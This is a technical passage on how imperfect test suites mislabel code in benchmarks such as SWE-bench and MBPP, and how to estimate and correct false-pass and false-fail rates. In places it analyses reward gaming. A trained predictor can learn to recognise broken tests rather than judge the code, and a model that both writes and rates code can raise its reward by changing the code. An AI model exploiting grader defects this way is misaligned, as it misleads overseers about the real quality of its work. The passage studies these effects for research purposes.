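GPT-5.6-sol's tests caught the most wrong patches, but they also rejected or failed to grade half of the correct ones. Both Claude models scored higher on J. The J values are slightly too low because a run without a clear verdict counts against the tests, whether the patch is wrong or correct.

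Errors in the official verdicts also lower these figures. If the two sets of tests err independently, the measured J is the true J multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the official tests' error rates. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.10, a measured J of 0.39 would mean a true J of 0.56. Lu and colleagues removed tasks with visibly poor official tests, so the actual reduction is probably smaller.

In some cases neither verdict is clearly right. One task concerns a setting for network addresses in the web server Caddy. The issue doesn't specify the order of the addresses or require an error when the setting is empty. Only the official tests check the order, and only the model's test requires the error.

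### Repaired tests and very strong agents

After OpenAI's audit, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, went through all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them. That is 66%, more than twice OpenAI's share of broken tasks, because they also fixed defects that may rarely change a verdict. The main defects were of these kinds:

| Main defect | Tasks | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
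| Faulty grading software or environment | 247 | Correct code fails |
| Tests require something the task doesn't state | 141 | Correct code fails |
| Task contradicts the tests | 15 | Correct code fails |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Wrong code passes |
| Task gives away part of the solution | 22 | Task becomes easier |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

The first row has little to do with the tests themselves. On some tasks, for example, the grading software started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file, crashed, and reported that no tests had run.

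The count of 34 tasks with weak tests is probably too low, because the team didn't search systematically for wrong patches that pass, whereas Yu and colleagues did. In one of the 34, a cache passed even though its read function always reported failure. The team removed nearly all the weak tests it found instead of strengthening them.

Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks and failed four. Even if all four failing patches were correct, β for this agent would be below 1%, unless well over a third of its passing patches are wrong.

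The same score is almost no evidence that α is low. At most four of the agent's wrong patches failed. If just six of its 638 passing patches are wrong, the agent wrote at most ten wrong patches and six of them passed, so α is at least 60% and J is at most 0.4.

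## How can a test suite's error rates be estimated, and how precisely?

Correcting for test errors requires both α, the share of wrong solutions that pass, and β, the share of correct solutions that fail. The team has to measure both rates under the same definition of "correct" that its predictions use. It also has to measure them on the kind of code its model now writes, because both rates can differ between agents and may shift as training changes the model.

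Tests can grade thousands of solutions quickly, while expert reviews are slow, so it would be convenient to estimate the test suite's error rates, α and β, from the test verdicts alone.

### What verdicts alone leave open

Knowing the exact pass probability q of every kind of solution is generally not enough to determine α and β. Suppose q ranges from 10% to 80%. The running example (α = 0.10, β = 0.20) produces this range if the success probability p ranges from 0 to 1. Perfect tests produce it if p ranges from 10% to 80%, and tests with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 produce it if p ranges from 6% to 88%. Any α up to the lowest q and any β up to one minus the highest q fit the data together, because p = (q − α)/J then stays between 0 and 1 for every solution.

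*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) describes the full set of explanations for noisy labels in general, and a mirror image of each one. For example, a suite that passes 80% of wrong code and only 10% of correct code would give the same verdicts as the running example if every p were replaced by 1 − p. Assuming that J is positive, which is safe for a real test suite, rules out the mirror images. The first ambiguity remains, and more verdicts can't reduce it. Resolving it takes expert labels, an assumption about the extreme cases, or additional checkers.

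### Auditing passes and fails

The most direct method is to have experts review a random sample of passing solutions and a random sample of failing ones. The first sample gives a, the share of passes that are wrong, and the second gives b, the share of fails that are correct. The tests supply the overall pass rate Q. Bayes' rule then gives

α = aQ/[aQ + (1 − b)(1 − Q)],

β = b(1 − Q)/[b(1 − Q) + (1 − a)Q].

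In the running example, where half of the solutions are correct, the experts would find that 11% of the solutions that pass are incorrect and 18% of those that fail are correct. With these values, the formulas return the test suite's true error rates.

The team can't skip reviewing fails. The next table keeps a at 11% and Q at 45% and varies the share of fails that are correct.

| Fails that are correct (b) | α | β | J |
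|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 18% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

An audit of passes alone can't distinguish these rows.

The values of a and b change with the mix of correct and wrong solutions, so a team also shouldn't reuse them on a new set. Suppose it measures them when half of the solutions are correct and applies them when only a fifth are. The pass rate on the new set is 24%, and the old shares give an estimate of 0.24 × 0.89 + 0.76 × 0.18 = 35% correct. Using α and β instead gives (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 20%, the true share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula for an overall rate to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

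Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated this situation for language models that grade answers. They held the true accuracy at 50% in the data to be graded and varied it from 25% to 75% in the expert-labeled data. Of the five estimates they compared, only the one built on the two error rates stayed unbiased. It relies on the grader having the same two error rates in both datasets.

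The audit also relies on correct expert labels. If the experts mislabel 5% of solutions at random, regardless of the test verdict, a random audit of the running example would give α = 0.135 and β = 0.235. These estimates make the tests look worse than they are, so the correction overshoots and turns a true 90% into 94%. Mistakes that the experts share with the tests make the tests look better than they are. If a wrong patch looks right to an expert for the same reason that it passes, the audit counts a false pass as a success and underestimates α.

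Stronger tests also make mistakes, so they can't replace the experts, but they can help choose what to review. Before training a model on MBPP, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Tasks with more of these solutions tended to be the ones where such solutions later earned more reward (rank correlation 0.80). Experts can review more solutions from those tasks, as long as each one gets less weight in the final error rates.

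### The range of pass probabilities

Menon and colleagues estimate the error rates without any expert labels, from the lowest and highest pass probabilities. Code that is certainly wrong passes with probability α, and code that is certainly correct passes with probability 1 − β. If the data contain both kinds, then

α = lowest q, and β = 1 − highest q.

Liu and Tao proposed the same estimator independently. It selects the explanation with the most test error among those that fit the verdicts.

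If no solution is certainly wrong, the lowest pass probability is α + J·p for some p above zero, which is more than α. Likewise, if no solution is certainly correct, one minus the highest pass probability is more than β. The estimates are then upper bounds, and they remain so when computed from the average pass rates of groups of solutions, because a group's average can't be below the lowest pass probability in it or above the highest.

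Coding agents' own confidence can supply such groups. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) stopped agents early to save money, partly by having the language model rate its confidence in a patch from 0 to 100. They grouped patches for SWE-bench Verified by this score and measured how many in each group passed. The table adds the bounds that follow from the groups with the lowest and highest scores.

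| Agent and model | Pass rate, confidence below 40 | Pass rate, confidence above 90 | α at most | β at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, GPT-5-mini | 8.7% | 63.6% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Agentless, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 78.2% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Trae, GPT-5-mini | 13.8% | 88.7% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Trae, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.9% | 92.6% | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The overall extremes, 8.7% and 92.6%, come from different agents and models, so combining them into one pair of bounds would assume that they all make the same kinds of mistakes. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated for this purpose. With GPT-5-mini, Agentless passed only 64% of the time when confidence was above 90, but the confidence groups still separate likely passes from likely failures.

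These bounds on α are hard to reconcile with the 36% that Yu and colleagues' stronger tests imply for the same benchmark. The choice of agents may explain part of the gap, but the likelier explanation is that error rates vary between solutions. Low-confidence patches are often plainly broken, so they rarely pass, while the wrong patches that do pass tend to look plausible and get high confidence scores. A group's pass rate therefore limits α only for that group.

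SWE-bench is an extreme example of this problem. An empty patch is certainly wrong, and it always fails because the benchmark includes tests chosen to fail on the old code. The developer's own patch counts as correct and always passes. Adding both to the data would give α = β = 0, no matter how many subtler patches the tests misclassify.

The estimator has statistical weaknesses too. Menon and colleagues warn that a simple model may predict probabilities close to 0% or 100% just because of its shape, so finding the real range requires a flexible model. The minimum and maximum are also sensitive to chance. If α = 0.10, a group of 20 certainly wrong solutions has a 12% chance of containing none that pass, and a team that used the lowest pass rate among many such groups would probably conclude that α is zero. Menon and colleagues suggest replacing the minimum and maximum with the 1st and 99th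 percentiles, measured on fresh solutions.

When the assumptions held, the method worked fairly well. On the spam dataset with heavy artificial noise, classifiers that used the estimated rates had an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 10.3% for those that used the true rates. Blanchard and colleagues show that no speed of convergence to the truth can be guaranteed for such estimates on every dataset. A guarantee requires a stronger condition, that some kinds of solution are always correct and others are always wrong. The estimation error then shrinks almost as fast as the sampling error in an ordinary survey.

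### Agreement among three checkers

A third method compares several imperfect checkers on the same solutions. It builds on a 1979 estimator by Dawid and Skene, which used several doctors' assessments of the same patients to work out how often each doctor erred, without knowing the right answers. The estimator alternates between estimating the truth from the assessments and estimating each doctor's error rates from that provisional truth.

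Liu and Chen solve a simpler version with equations. Suppose three test suites have the same α and β, and their errors are independent once it is fixed whether the code is correct. Let P be the share of correct solutions, Q₁ the share that one suite passes, Q₂ the share that two given suites both pass, and Q₃ the share that all three pass. Then

Q₁ = P(1 − β) + (1 − P)α,

Q₂ = P(1 − β)² + (1 − P)α²,

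Q₃ = P(1 − β)³ + (1 − P)α³.

These are three equations with three unknowns. To solve them, let s be the sum of the two pass rates, (1 − β) + α, and t their product. Some algebra gives

s = (Q₃ − Q₁Q₂)/(Q₂ − Q₁²) and t = sQ₁ − Q₂,

and the two pass rates are the solutions of x² − sx + t = 0.

For example, suppose each suite passes 5,200 of 10,000 solutions, any two suites both pass 3,880, and all three pass 3,076. Then s = (0.3076 − 0.52 × 0.388)/(0.388 − 0.52²) = 0.9 and t = 0.9 × 0.52 − 0.388 = 0.08. The equation x² − 0.9x + 0.08 = 0 has roots 0.8 and 0.1. If 0.8 is the pass rate of correct code, then β = 0.20, α = 0.10 and P = (0.52 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.60.

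The equations can't determine which pass rate belongs to the correct code, since the mirror image described earlier fits equally well. Liu and Chen therefore need one more bit of information, such as whether most of the solutions are correct. They also prove that, if the assumptions hold, agreement among four or more checkers adds no information beyond the three equations.

The weak point is the assumption that the suites' errors are independent. Suppose the same 10% of wrong solutions pass all three suites, while false fails remain independent. Each suite still has α = 0.10 and β = 0.20, but now two suites both pass 4,240 solutions and all three pass 3,472. The equations give β = 0.18, close to the true rate, but α = 0.006, far below it, because the method treats agreement between suites as evidence of correctness. If the three suites are copies of one suite, their verdicts always agree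 and both estimated error rates are zero, whatever the real ones are.

A fourth suite can sometimes reveal the problem. If it has the same blind spot, 154 of the 10,000 solutions would pass exactly one of the four suites, compared with the 211 expected from the estimated rates. This check would not work if all four suites were identical, because their results would fit the equations perfectly.

In practice, test suites are likely to share some errors. Test writers who read the same incomplete issue may miss the same requirement, and tests built around one developer's fix may all require its incidental details. Language models used as judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges are worth only about two independent votes, fewer than the three that the equations need. Even when suites are written separately, their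 errors will be correlated if some tasks are harder to test than others. For example, if α is 0.40 for a quarter of the wrong solutions and zero for the rest, the average is 0.10, but the equations give 0.03.

Of the three methods, the audit makes the weakest assumptions about the tests, and it is the only one whose main error a team can reduce by auditing more. The range and the agreement rates work better as cross-checks.

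### How errors in the rates carry over

Any estimate of α and β will be somewhat off, and the correction magnifies the error. Differentiating p = (q − α)/(1 − α − β) gives

change in p per unit of error in α = −(1 − p)/J,

change in p per unit of error in β = p/J.

An overestimate of α makes the corrected probability too low, and an overestimate of β makes it too high. Errors in α matter mainly for code that is probably wrong, and errors in β for code that is probably correct. In the running example, overestimating β by 3 points raises a true probability of 90% to about 94%, while overestimating α by 3 points lowers it by only 0.4 points. At a true probability of 10%, the sizes of the two effects are reversed.

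For larger errors, the formulas are exact if J is calculated from the estimated rates instead of the true ones. They apply to the forward correction, the backward correction and conversion after training, because all three have the same optimum.

Dividing by J makes weak tests much harder to correct. At J = 0.35, the same 3-point error in β would shift a 90% prediction by nearly 8 points. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which uses language models to judge other language models, J was about 0.44, and small errors in the measured rates were enough to cause large errors in the corrected result.

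### How large the audit has to be

If experts check n wrong solutions, the 95% margin of error for α is about 1.96 × √(α(1 − α)/n). In the running example, a margin of 3 points requires 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90/0.03² ≈ 380 wrong solutions. The same margin for β requires 1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80/0.03² ≈ 680 correct solutions. Together, these two margins give a corrected probability a margin of about 3 points at p = 50% and 4 points at p = 10% or 90%.

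Nobody knows in advance which solutions are correct, so if half of them are, a simple random sample needs about 1,370 reviews to include 680 correct ones. Sampling passes and fails separately takes fewer reviews because the pass rate is already known from the tests. About 800 reviews, split into 280 passes and 520 fails, give the same margins. If only a fifth of the solutions are correct, even an audit that divides its reviews well between passes and fails needs about 2,700, mostly of fails, because only 5% of the fails are then correct.

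These numbers assume that the reviewed solutions are independent. Several attempts at one task are not, because a weak test passes the same wrong program every time. Zhang found that only 48% of the disputed passes on MBPP were wrong, based on a review of 2,821 solutions. If those solutions were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. Allowing for repeated tasks gives a range from 36% to 61%, about as wide as 66 independent solutions would give. *Checking the Checkers* reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same question. With that correlation, reviewing all eight gives less information than two independent reviews. An audit should therefore cover as many tasks as possible, ideally with one solution from each. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so an audit of 800 patches would have to repeat some.

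The best division of the work depends on which predictions matter. For a group of solutions with success probability p, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²α(1 − α)/m₀ + p²β(1 − β)/m₁]/J²,

where n is the number of test verdicts and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that the experts checked. More test runs shrink only the first term. The other two are the squared sensitivities from above multiplied by the variances of the estimated rates. At p = 0.9, the running example calls for 12 correct solutions for every wrong one, and at p = 0.5 for four correct to three wrong. A team that accepts patches only above 97% should therefore spend nearly all of its effort on β. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten solutions of each kind to get rough rates, and then dividing the rest of the budget accordingly.

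A team that wants only the overall share of correct solutions may not need α and β, because it could count how many solutions in a random sample the experts judge correct. Lee and colleagues show that when the error rates are equal, estimating α and β from the same number of expert labels can beat this count only if J is above 0.71. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, was good enough. Training a predictor, however, requires grades for thousands of individual solutions.

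### When a correction is worse than none

Without correction, the error is q − p, which depends on p and is zero at the crossing point. The next table compares this error with the standard error that a correction adds when the rates are estimated from a small or a large audit of the running example.

| Chance that the code is correct (p) | Error without correction (points) | 50 wrong and 50 correct checked | 380 wrong and 680 correct checked |
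|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| 33% | 0 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 17.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

The small audit clearly helps at 90%, makes almost no difference at 50%, and hurts near the crossing point. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that epidemiologists have known about this risk for decades. Greiner showed in 2003 that an estimate corrected with the Rogan–Gladen formula can have a larger average squared error than the raw one.

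Correcting for only one kind of error is a more common mistake, because so many audits look only at passes. If a team knows that α is 0.10 and assumes that β is zero, it converts a pass probability of 73% to (0.73 − 0.10)/0.90 = 70%. The true chance that the solution is correct is 90%, so the uncorrected 73% was closer. In the running example, this one-sided correction is less accurate than no correction for every solution with more than a 19% chance of being correct. It always lowers the prediction, which was already too low above the crossing point.

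The worst failures come from applying error rates measured on one model to another. Fiedler had language models judge the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single pair of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so rates measured on one model didn't fit the other. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but widened the interval to −64 to +53 points. When J is that low, the verdicts contain too little information for any correction to work, and the team needs better tests or more expert labels.

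## What if the errors depend on the task and the solution?

The corrections so far use one false-pass rate and one false-fail rate for every task, but real error rates vary between tasks. The pylint tests that import `get_annotation` fail nearly every correct patch that doesn't happen to use that name, so the false-fail rate β is close to 1 for that task. Many other test suites check only what the task description asks for, so their β is close to 0, and an average β would be inaccurate for both kinds of task.

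False passes also cluster by task. In Zhang's MBPP experiment, an audit flagged some tasks before training. During training, the share of solutions that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was 43.8 percentage points higher on those tasks than on clean ones. Task difficulty doesn't explain this, since controlling for it lowered the rank correlation between the early audit and the later false passes only from 0.80 to 0.79.

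This is task-dependent noise: α and β vary with the task, the solution, or both.

### One correction for two kinds of task

Suppose that 30% of tasks are broken, with β = 0.8, and that the tests for the other 70% never fail correct code. α is 0.10 on every task. If correct solutions are equally common on both kinds of task, an audit of the whole set finds β = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so J = 0.66. The last column of the table applies the correction (q − 0.10)/0.66.

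| Task | Chance that the code is correct (p) | Chance that it passes (q) | Corrected with average rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.23 |
| Broken | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Broken | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For good code on a sound task, the raw prediction of 91% was almost right, but the correction raises it to 123%, which the team has to clip to 100%. For equally good code on a broken task, the corrected prediction is 14%.

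These errors cancel out in the average. For code with a 90% chance of being correct, the corrected figures average 0.7 × 1.23 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.90 over both kinds of task, which is right. Clipping 1.23 to 1 then lowers the average to 0.74.

These errors also distort the ranking, which class-conditional noise preserved. A solution with a 90% chance of being correct on a broken task ties with one that has a 10% chance on a sound task, because both pass 19% of the time. A solution that is certainly correct on a broken task passes 20% of the time, so it ranks below one with a 12% chance of being correct on a sound task, which passes 21% of the time. Correcting with a single pair of rates can't fix the order, because a higher q always gives a higher corrected figure.

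### Learning the defect instead of the code

How much damage this does depends on the predictor's inputs. If they don't help distinguish broken tasks from sound ones, then for code with a 90% chance of being correct, the predictor gives the average pass rate over both kinds of task, 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 69%, and the correction turns this into 90%. A single pair of rates is enough as long as the inputs don't help predict which tests are broken. Liu, Wang and Chen set this same condition for surrogate scoring rules.

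A capable model can probably predict when the tests will be wrong. The task description may be suspiciously vague, or the model may have memorized the developers' fix. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified tasks for up to 15 turns each, all three reproduced details of the original fix or the task text for some tasks. A predictor that has memorized `get_annotation` from the pylint fix can predict that a patch without it will fail the tests, however good the patch is.

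Training rewards a predictor for recognizing broken tasks. Suppose that, on both broken and sound tasks, half of the solutions have a 90% chance of being correct and half have a 10% chance. A predictor that judges the code perfectly but can't recognize broken tasks has an average Brier score of 0.175 against the tests. If it learns to recognize them, its score improves to 0.120 (lower is better). But its AUC against the truth falls from 0.90 to 0.82, because it now gives good code on broken tasks the same prediction as bad code on sound ones.

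On broken tasks, training barely rewards a model for telling good solutions from bad ones. The gain from doing so is proportional to J², which is 0.81 on sound tasks and 0.01 on broken ones. A model that predicts 15% for every solution on a broken task is never more than 5 percentage points from the best possible prediction of the verdict. That model has learned to predict the defect in the tests, and further training on these tasks would teach it little about the quality of the code.

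This tendency could carry over to real use. A user's request may be just as vague as a broken benchmark task, but no hidden test will reject a good answer to it. A predictor trained on broken tasks would probably underrate good code written for vague requests.

### Three unknowns behind every pass rate

Let x stand for everything the predictor sees about a task and a solution. The pass probability is then

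q(x) = α(x) + [1 − α(x) − β(x)]·p(x).

In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove this for yes-or-no labels in general. They also show that the backward correction stays unbiased if it uses the right α(x) and β(x) for each case. The forward correction still has its optimum at p(x) for the same reason as before.

Those rates can't be estimated from the verdicts alone. For each x, the verdicts determine at most one number, q(x), which depends on three unknowns. If a kind of solution passes 19% of the time, the task may be sound and the code 10% likely to be correct, the task may be broken and the code 90% likely to be correct, or the tests may be perfect and the code 19% likely to be correct. More verdicts would only make the estimate of the 19% pass rate more precise.

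Under class-conditional noise, all solutions share the same two error rates, so the lowest and highest pass probabilities in the whole dataset limit those rates. When the errors depend on the task and the solution, those extremes provide no information about the rates on other tasks. Running the tests again doesn't help estimate the rates either, because a deterministic suite returns the same verdict for the same program.

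Suppose, for example, that every solution fails the tests on a tenth of the tasks. These solutions could all be wrong, or they could all be correct and the tests reject them anyway. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so any method that labels solutions from verdicts alone must mislabel at least half of these solutions in one of the cases. If every task has the same number of solutions, that is at least 5% of all solutions.

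Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that, without clean labels or strong assumptions, the worst-case error of any yes-or-no classifier has a lower bound proportional to the average noise rate. Training directly on the noisy labels already achieves the best available guarantee, so changing the loss function cannot improve that guarantee in general.

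Most of the robust losses and corrections in the earlier sections come from work that assumes errors don't depend on the input, as the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes. The survey also describes a statistical test that rejected this assumption for Clothing1M, the set of clothing photos on which the corrections of Patrini and colleagues gained less than one point of accuracy. Input-dependent errors may be part of the reason the gain was so small.

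### What can still be learned

A model can still learn something from noisy labels when the errors depend on the task and the solution. Menon and colleagues (2016) study which decisions and rankings it can learn, assuming that α(x) + β(x) is below 1 in every case, so that a pass is always at least weak evidence of correctness.

If the two error rates are equal in each case, α(x) = β(x) = f(x), then p is above one half exactly when q is. The shared rate f(x) can vary from case to case and doesn't need to be known. A model whose yes-or-no decisions are close to the best possible when judged by the tests is also close to the best possible when judged by the truth, though the gap can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − 2f), where f is the highest value of f(x). If the highest error rate is 0.4, that factor is 5.

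One half is the only cut-off with this property. For any other cut-off t, p is above t exactly when q is above t + f(x)(1 − 2t). A team that accepts patches with p above 97% would therefore need a cut-off for q of 88% where f(x) is 0.1 and 69% where f(x) is 0.3. Cutting at the average also fails here, although it worked for class-conditional noise even when the rates were unequal and unknown.

Tests are unlikely to meet the equal-rates condition. In the mixture example, p is above one half when q is above 55% on a sound task, or above 15% on a broken one. Since no solution to a broken task passes more than 20% of the time, a cut-off at q = 50% rejects all of them.

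For rankings, the 2016 paper allows unequal rates but requires a particular pattern, which has three parts:

- Both error rates depend only on a score that puts solutions in the same order as p.
- Both rates are highest for the most uncertain cases, near p = ½, and fall or stay level towards either end.
- The difference β − α never increases as the score rises.

Under these conditions, a higher p always means a higher q, so the ranking with the best AUC against the tests also has the best AUC against the truth. The conditions fit human labelers, who make more mistakes on difficult cases, but not a test that requires a name the task never states, because such a test is as likely to reject obviously correct code as doubtful code.

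The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Wrong patches that look plausible probably pass more often than plainly broken ones, so α rises with p. This violates the second condition but preserves the ranking if β stays the same, because q increases with both p and α. A ranking of several solutions to one task may therefore be trustworthy even when a ranking across tasks isn't.

The paper also shows that an algorithm called Isotron can learn such rankings without knowing the error rates. It fits a weighted sum of the inputs and a rising curve that turns the sum into a probability. In a test on handwritten 6s and 7s, Menon and colleagues flipped labels more often near the boundary between the two digits. With 30% of the labels flipped, Isotron's accuracy on clean data was 95.7%, against 94.5% for an ordinary linear method. With 45% flipped, the accuracies were 81% and 69%. But Isotron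 learns the curve for q, and none of these results recovers p, so they can help a team choose which patches to review but not estimate how likely each patch is to be correct.

### Evidence from language models

*Checking the Checkers* concludes that noise corrections work when errors are class-conditional and fail when they depend on the question. For the second claim, it cites *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model, on math problems and rewarded answers that matched a reference answer. For the wrong references, they used the model's own incorrect answers. They first checked these with GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker, and a GPT-5 judge, and removed the 16.4% that turned out to be correct.

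With half of the references wrong, they tried five modified training algorithms, including a forward correction adapted to reinforcement learning and given the true noise rate. None of the five beat ordinary training on the same data by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on clean data.

The mixture example suggests why. On a question with a wrong reference, the correct answer always fails and one particular wrong answer always passes, so J is negative. On the other questions, the grading is close to perfect. The 50% noise rate is an average over the dataset and doesn't describe any single question. The wrong references were also answers that the model already tended to give. When all references were wrong, the model's average training reward was 149% higher than on clean data.

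Zhu and Kang found the same with natural errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found mistakes in 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples, with the forward correction set to an error rate of 0.62, were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on repaired examples. For GPT-OSS-120B, training with the correction gave significantly worse results than training without it.

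Errors that the model can't anticipate seem to do less harm, even if they are tied to particular questions. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by another team that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. This fits the earlier result that a single correction works when the predictor can't recognize broken tasks. But not every model tolerates such errors, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the team reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

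All of these experiments measured the accuracy of answers to math and database questions. They didn't test stated probabilities or code, so they support the argument about calibration only indirectly.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) is the source of the 0.53 correlation (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56) between a checker's errors on eight attempts at the same question, which *Checking the Checkers* also reports. The data are 24,998 math questions, each with eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B. With this correlation, eight attempts carry as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. For comparison, false fails on the same task have a correlation of 0.74 in the mixture example and zero under class-conditional noise.

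The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Xin calculated it from the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, without human labels, and warns that question difficulty may explain part of it. Answers to the same question tend to pass or fail together because they share its difficulty, even if the checker's errors are independent.

The same study has more direct evidence that errors depend on the solution. People labeled 5,556 of the answers as correct or incorrect. A checker that compares numerical values agreed with these labels on every answer with a unit that it graded, but only 75% of the time on answers that ended with a period. Exact text matching did worse on answers with units, agreeing with the labels on 60% of them, compared with 89% of answers with square roots.

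### Separate rates for groups of tasks

If a team can sort its tasks into groups with similar tests, it can measure α and β and apply the correction separately in each group. In the mixture example, this correctly gives (0.91 − 0.10)/0.90 = 90% on sound tasks and (0.19 − 0.10)/0.10 = 90% on broken ones.

The result for broken tasks, however, is sensitive to small errors in β because J is only 0.10. If the team measures β for these tasks as 0.77 instead of 0.80, the corrected figure drops from 90% to 69%. If it measures 0.83, the figure rises to 129%. For such a group, it is safer to report that the tests provide almost no information.

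Estimating separate rates also takes more expert reviews. The audit in the previous section needed about 800 for one pair of rates, so five similar groups would need about 4,000. The tasks in each group also need tests with similar error rates. Grouping tasks by project or programming language helps little if every project has a few tests that require names the task description doesn't give. Quickly reading each description alongside its tests would probably be a better way to group tasks, as would an early check with stronger tests like Zhang's.

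### Repairing or removing flawed tasks

A team can also repair the worst tests or drop the tasks that use them. False passes on MBPP are so concentrated that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false passes, according to *Checking the Checkers*. On BIRD, one researcher proposed each repair and a second checked it. Using the repaired examples in ordinary training raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

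Screening rarely catches everything. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, but its later audit still found many unfair tests in those tasks. Suppose a screen removes 80% of the broken tasks in the mixture example. Broken tasks then make up 8% of the remainder, and the average β falls to 0.06. For code with a 90% chance of being correct, the single correction now gives 97% on sound tasks, much closer than the earlier 123%. On the remaining broken tasks, it gives 11%, slightly worse than before.

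The screen has to check the tests themselves, because the verdicts don't distinguish hard tasks from broken ones. Dropping every task with a low pass rate would remove both, and the model would get no training in judging its work on hard tasks, where overconfidence is a particular risk.

### Answering with an interval

When a team can't measure the rates for each task, it may still be able to limit them. Suppose that α(x) is never more than a and β(x) is never more than b. (In earlier sections, a and b stood for shares of passes and fails; here they are upper limits on the error rates.) The pass probability is the sum of two parts,

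q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

The second part can't be negative and β is at most b, so q is at least (1 − b)p. This gives the upper limit p ≤ q/(1 − b). For the lower limit, 1 − β is at most 1 and α is at most a, so q is at most p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a)p. Together,

(q − a)/(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ q/(1 − b),

with any result below 0 or above 1 clipped.

For example, if a = 0.15 and b = 0.25, a solution with a 73% chance of passing has between a 68% and a 97% chance of being correct. No analysis of the verdicts can narrow this range. The chance is 68% if α = 0.15 and β = 0, and 97% if α = 0 and β = 0.25.

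In the mixture example, a = 0.10 and b = 0.80, so high predictions are much more informative than low ones. A pass probability of 91% means that the code has at least a 90% chance of being correct, because these tests seldom pass wrong code. With a pass probability of 19%, that chance could be anywhere from 10% to 95%, because some of the tests reject most correct code.

The lower limit depends only on a, so a team doesn't need β to decide which patches to accept without review. With a = 0.10, any patch with a pass probability of at least 97.3% has at least a 97% chance of being correct. Patches on broken tasks never reach that level, so the team would have to review them all, but it wouldn't accept a bad patch because of a misleading correction.

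The limit a is hard to find because it must hold for every kind of case the predictor can distinguish, and a limit on the average α isn't enough. The audits of real repositories put the average α between about 0.2 and 0.4, and α must be well above that for some tasks. If a is 0.4, a pass probability of 91% guarantees only an 85% chance that the solution is correct, and if a is 0.8, only 55%. Where a weak test suite accepts almost any plausible patch, a is close to 1, and the guaranteed chance of correctness is zero for every pass probability below a.

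## What changes when the model that predicts also writes the code?

The corrections so far assume that the code is fixed and that training changes only the stated probability. If the same model writes the code and predicts whether it works, the reward affects both the code and the prediction, so the model can also raise its score by changing its code.

### RLCR: one reward for both jobs

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and then states a probability r that the answer is right. It earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of r. With test verdicts as grades, the reward is

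z − (r − z)² = 2rz − r².

The two sides are equal because z is either 0 or 1, so z² = z. A solution rated 90% earns 0.99 if it passes and −0.81 if it fails.

If the grades are perfect, z equals y and the average reward is

2rp − r² = p² − (r − p)².

If the code has probability p of succeeding, the model's best prediction is p, which earns an expected reward of p². This reward rises with p, so better code earns more. The Brier score alone wouldn't guarantee this, because a model could get a perfect score by writing code that is sure to fail and rating it 0%.

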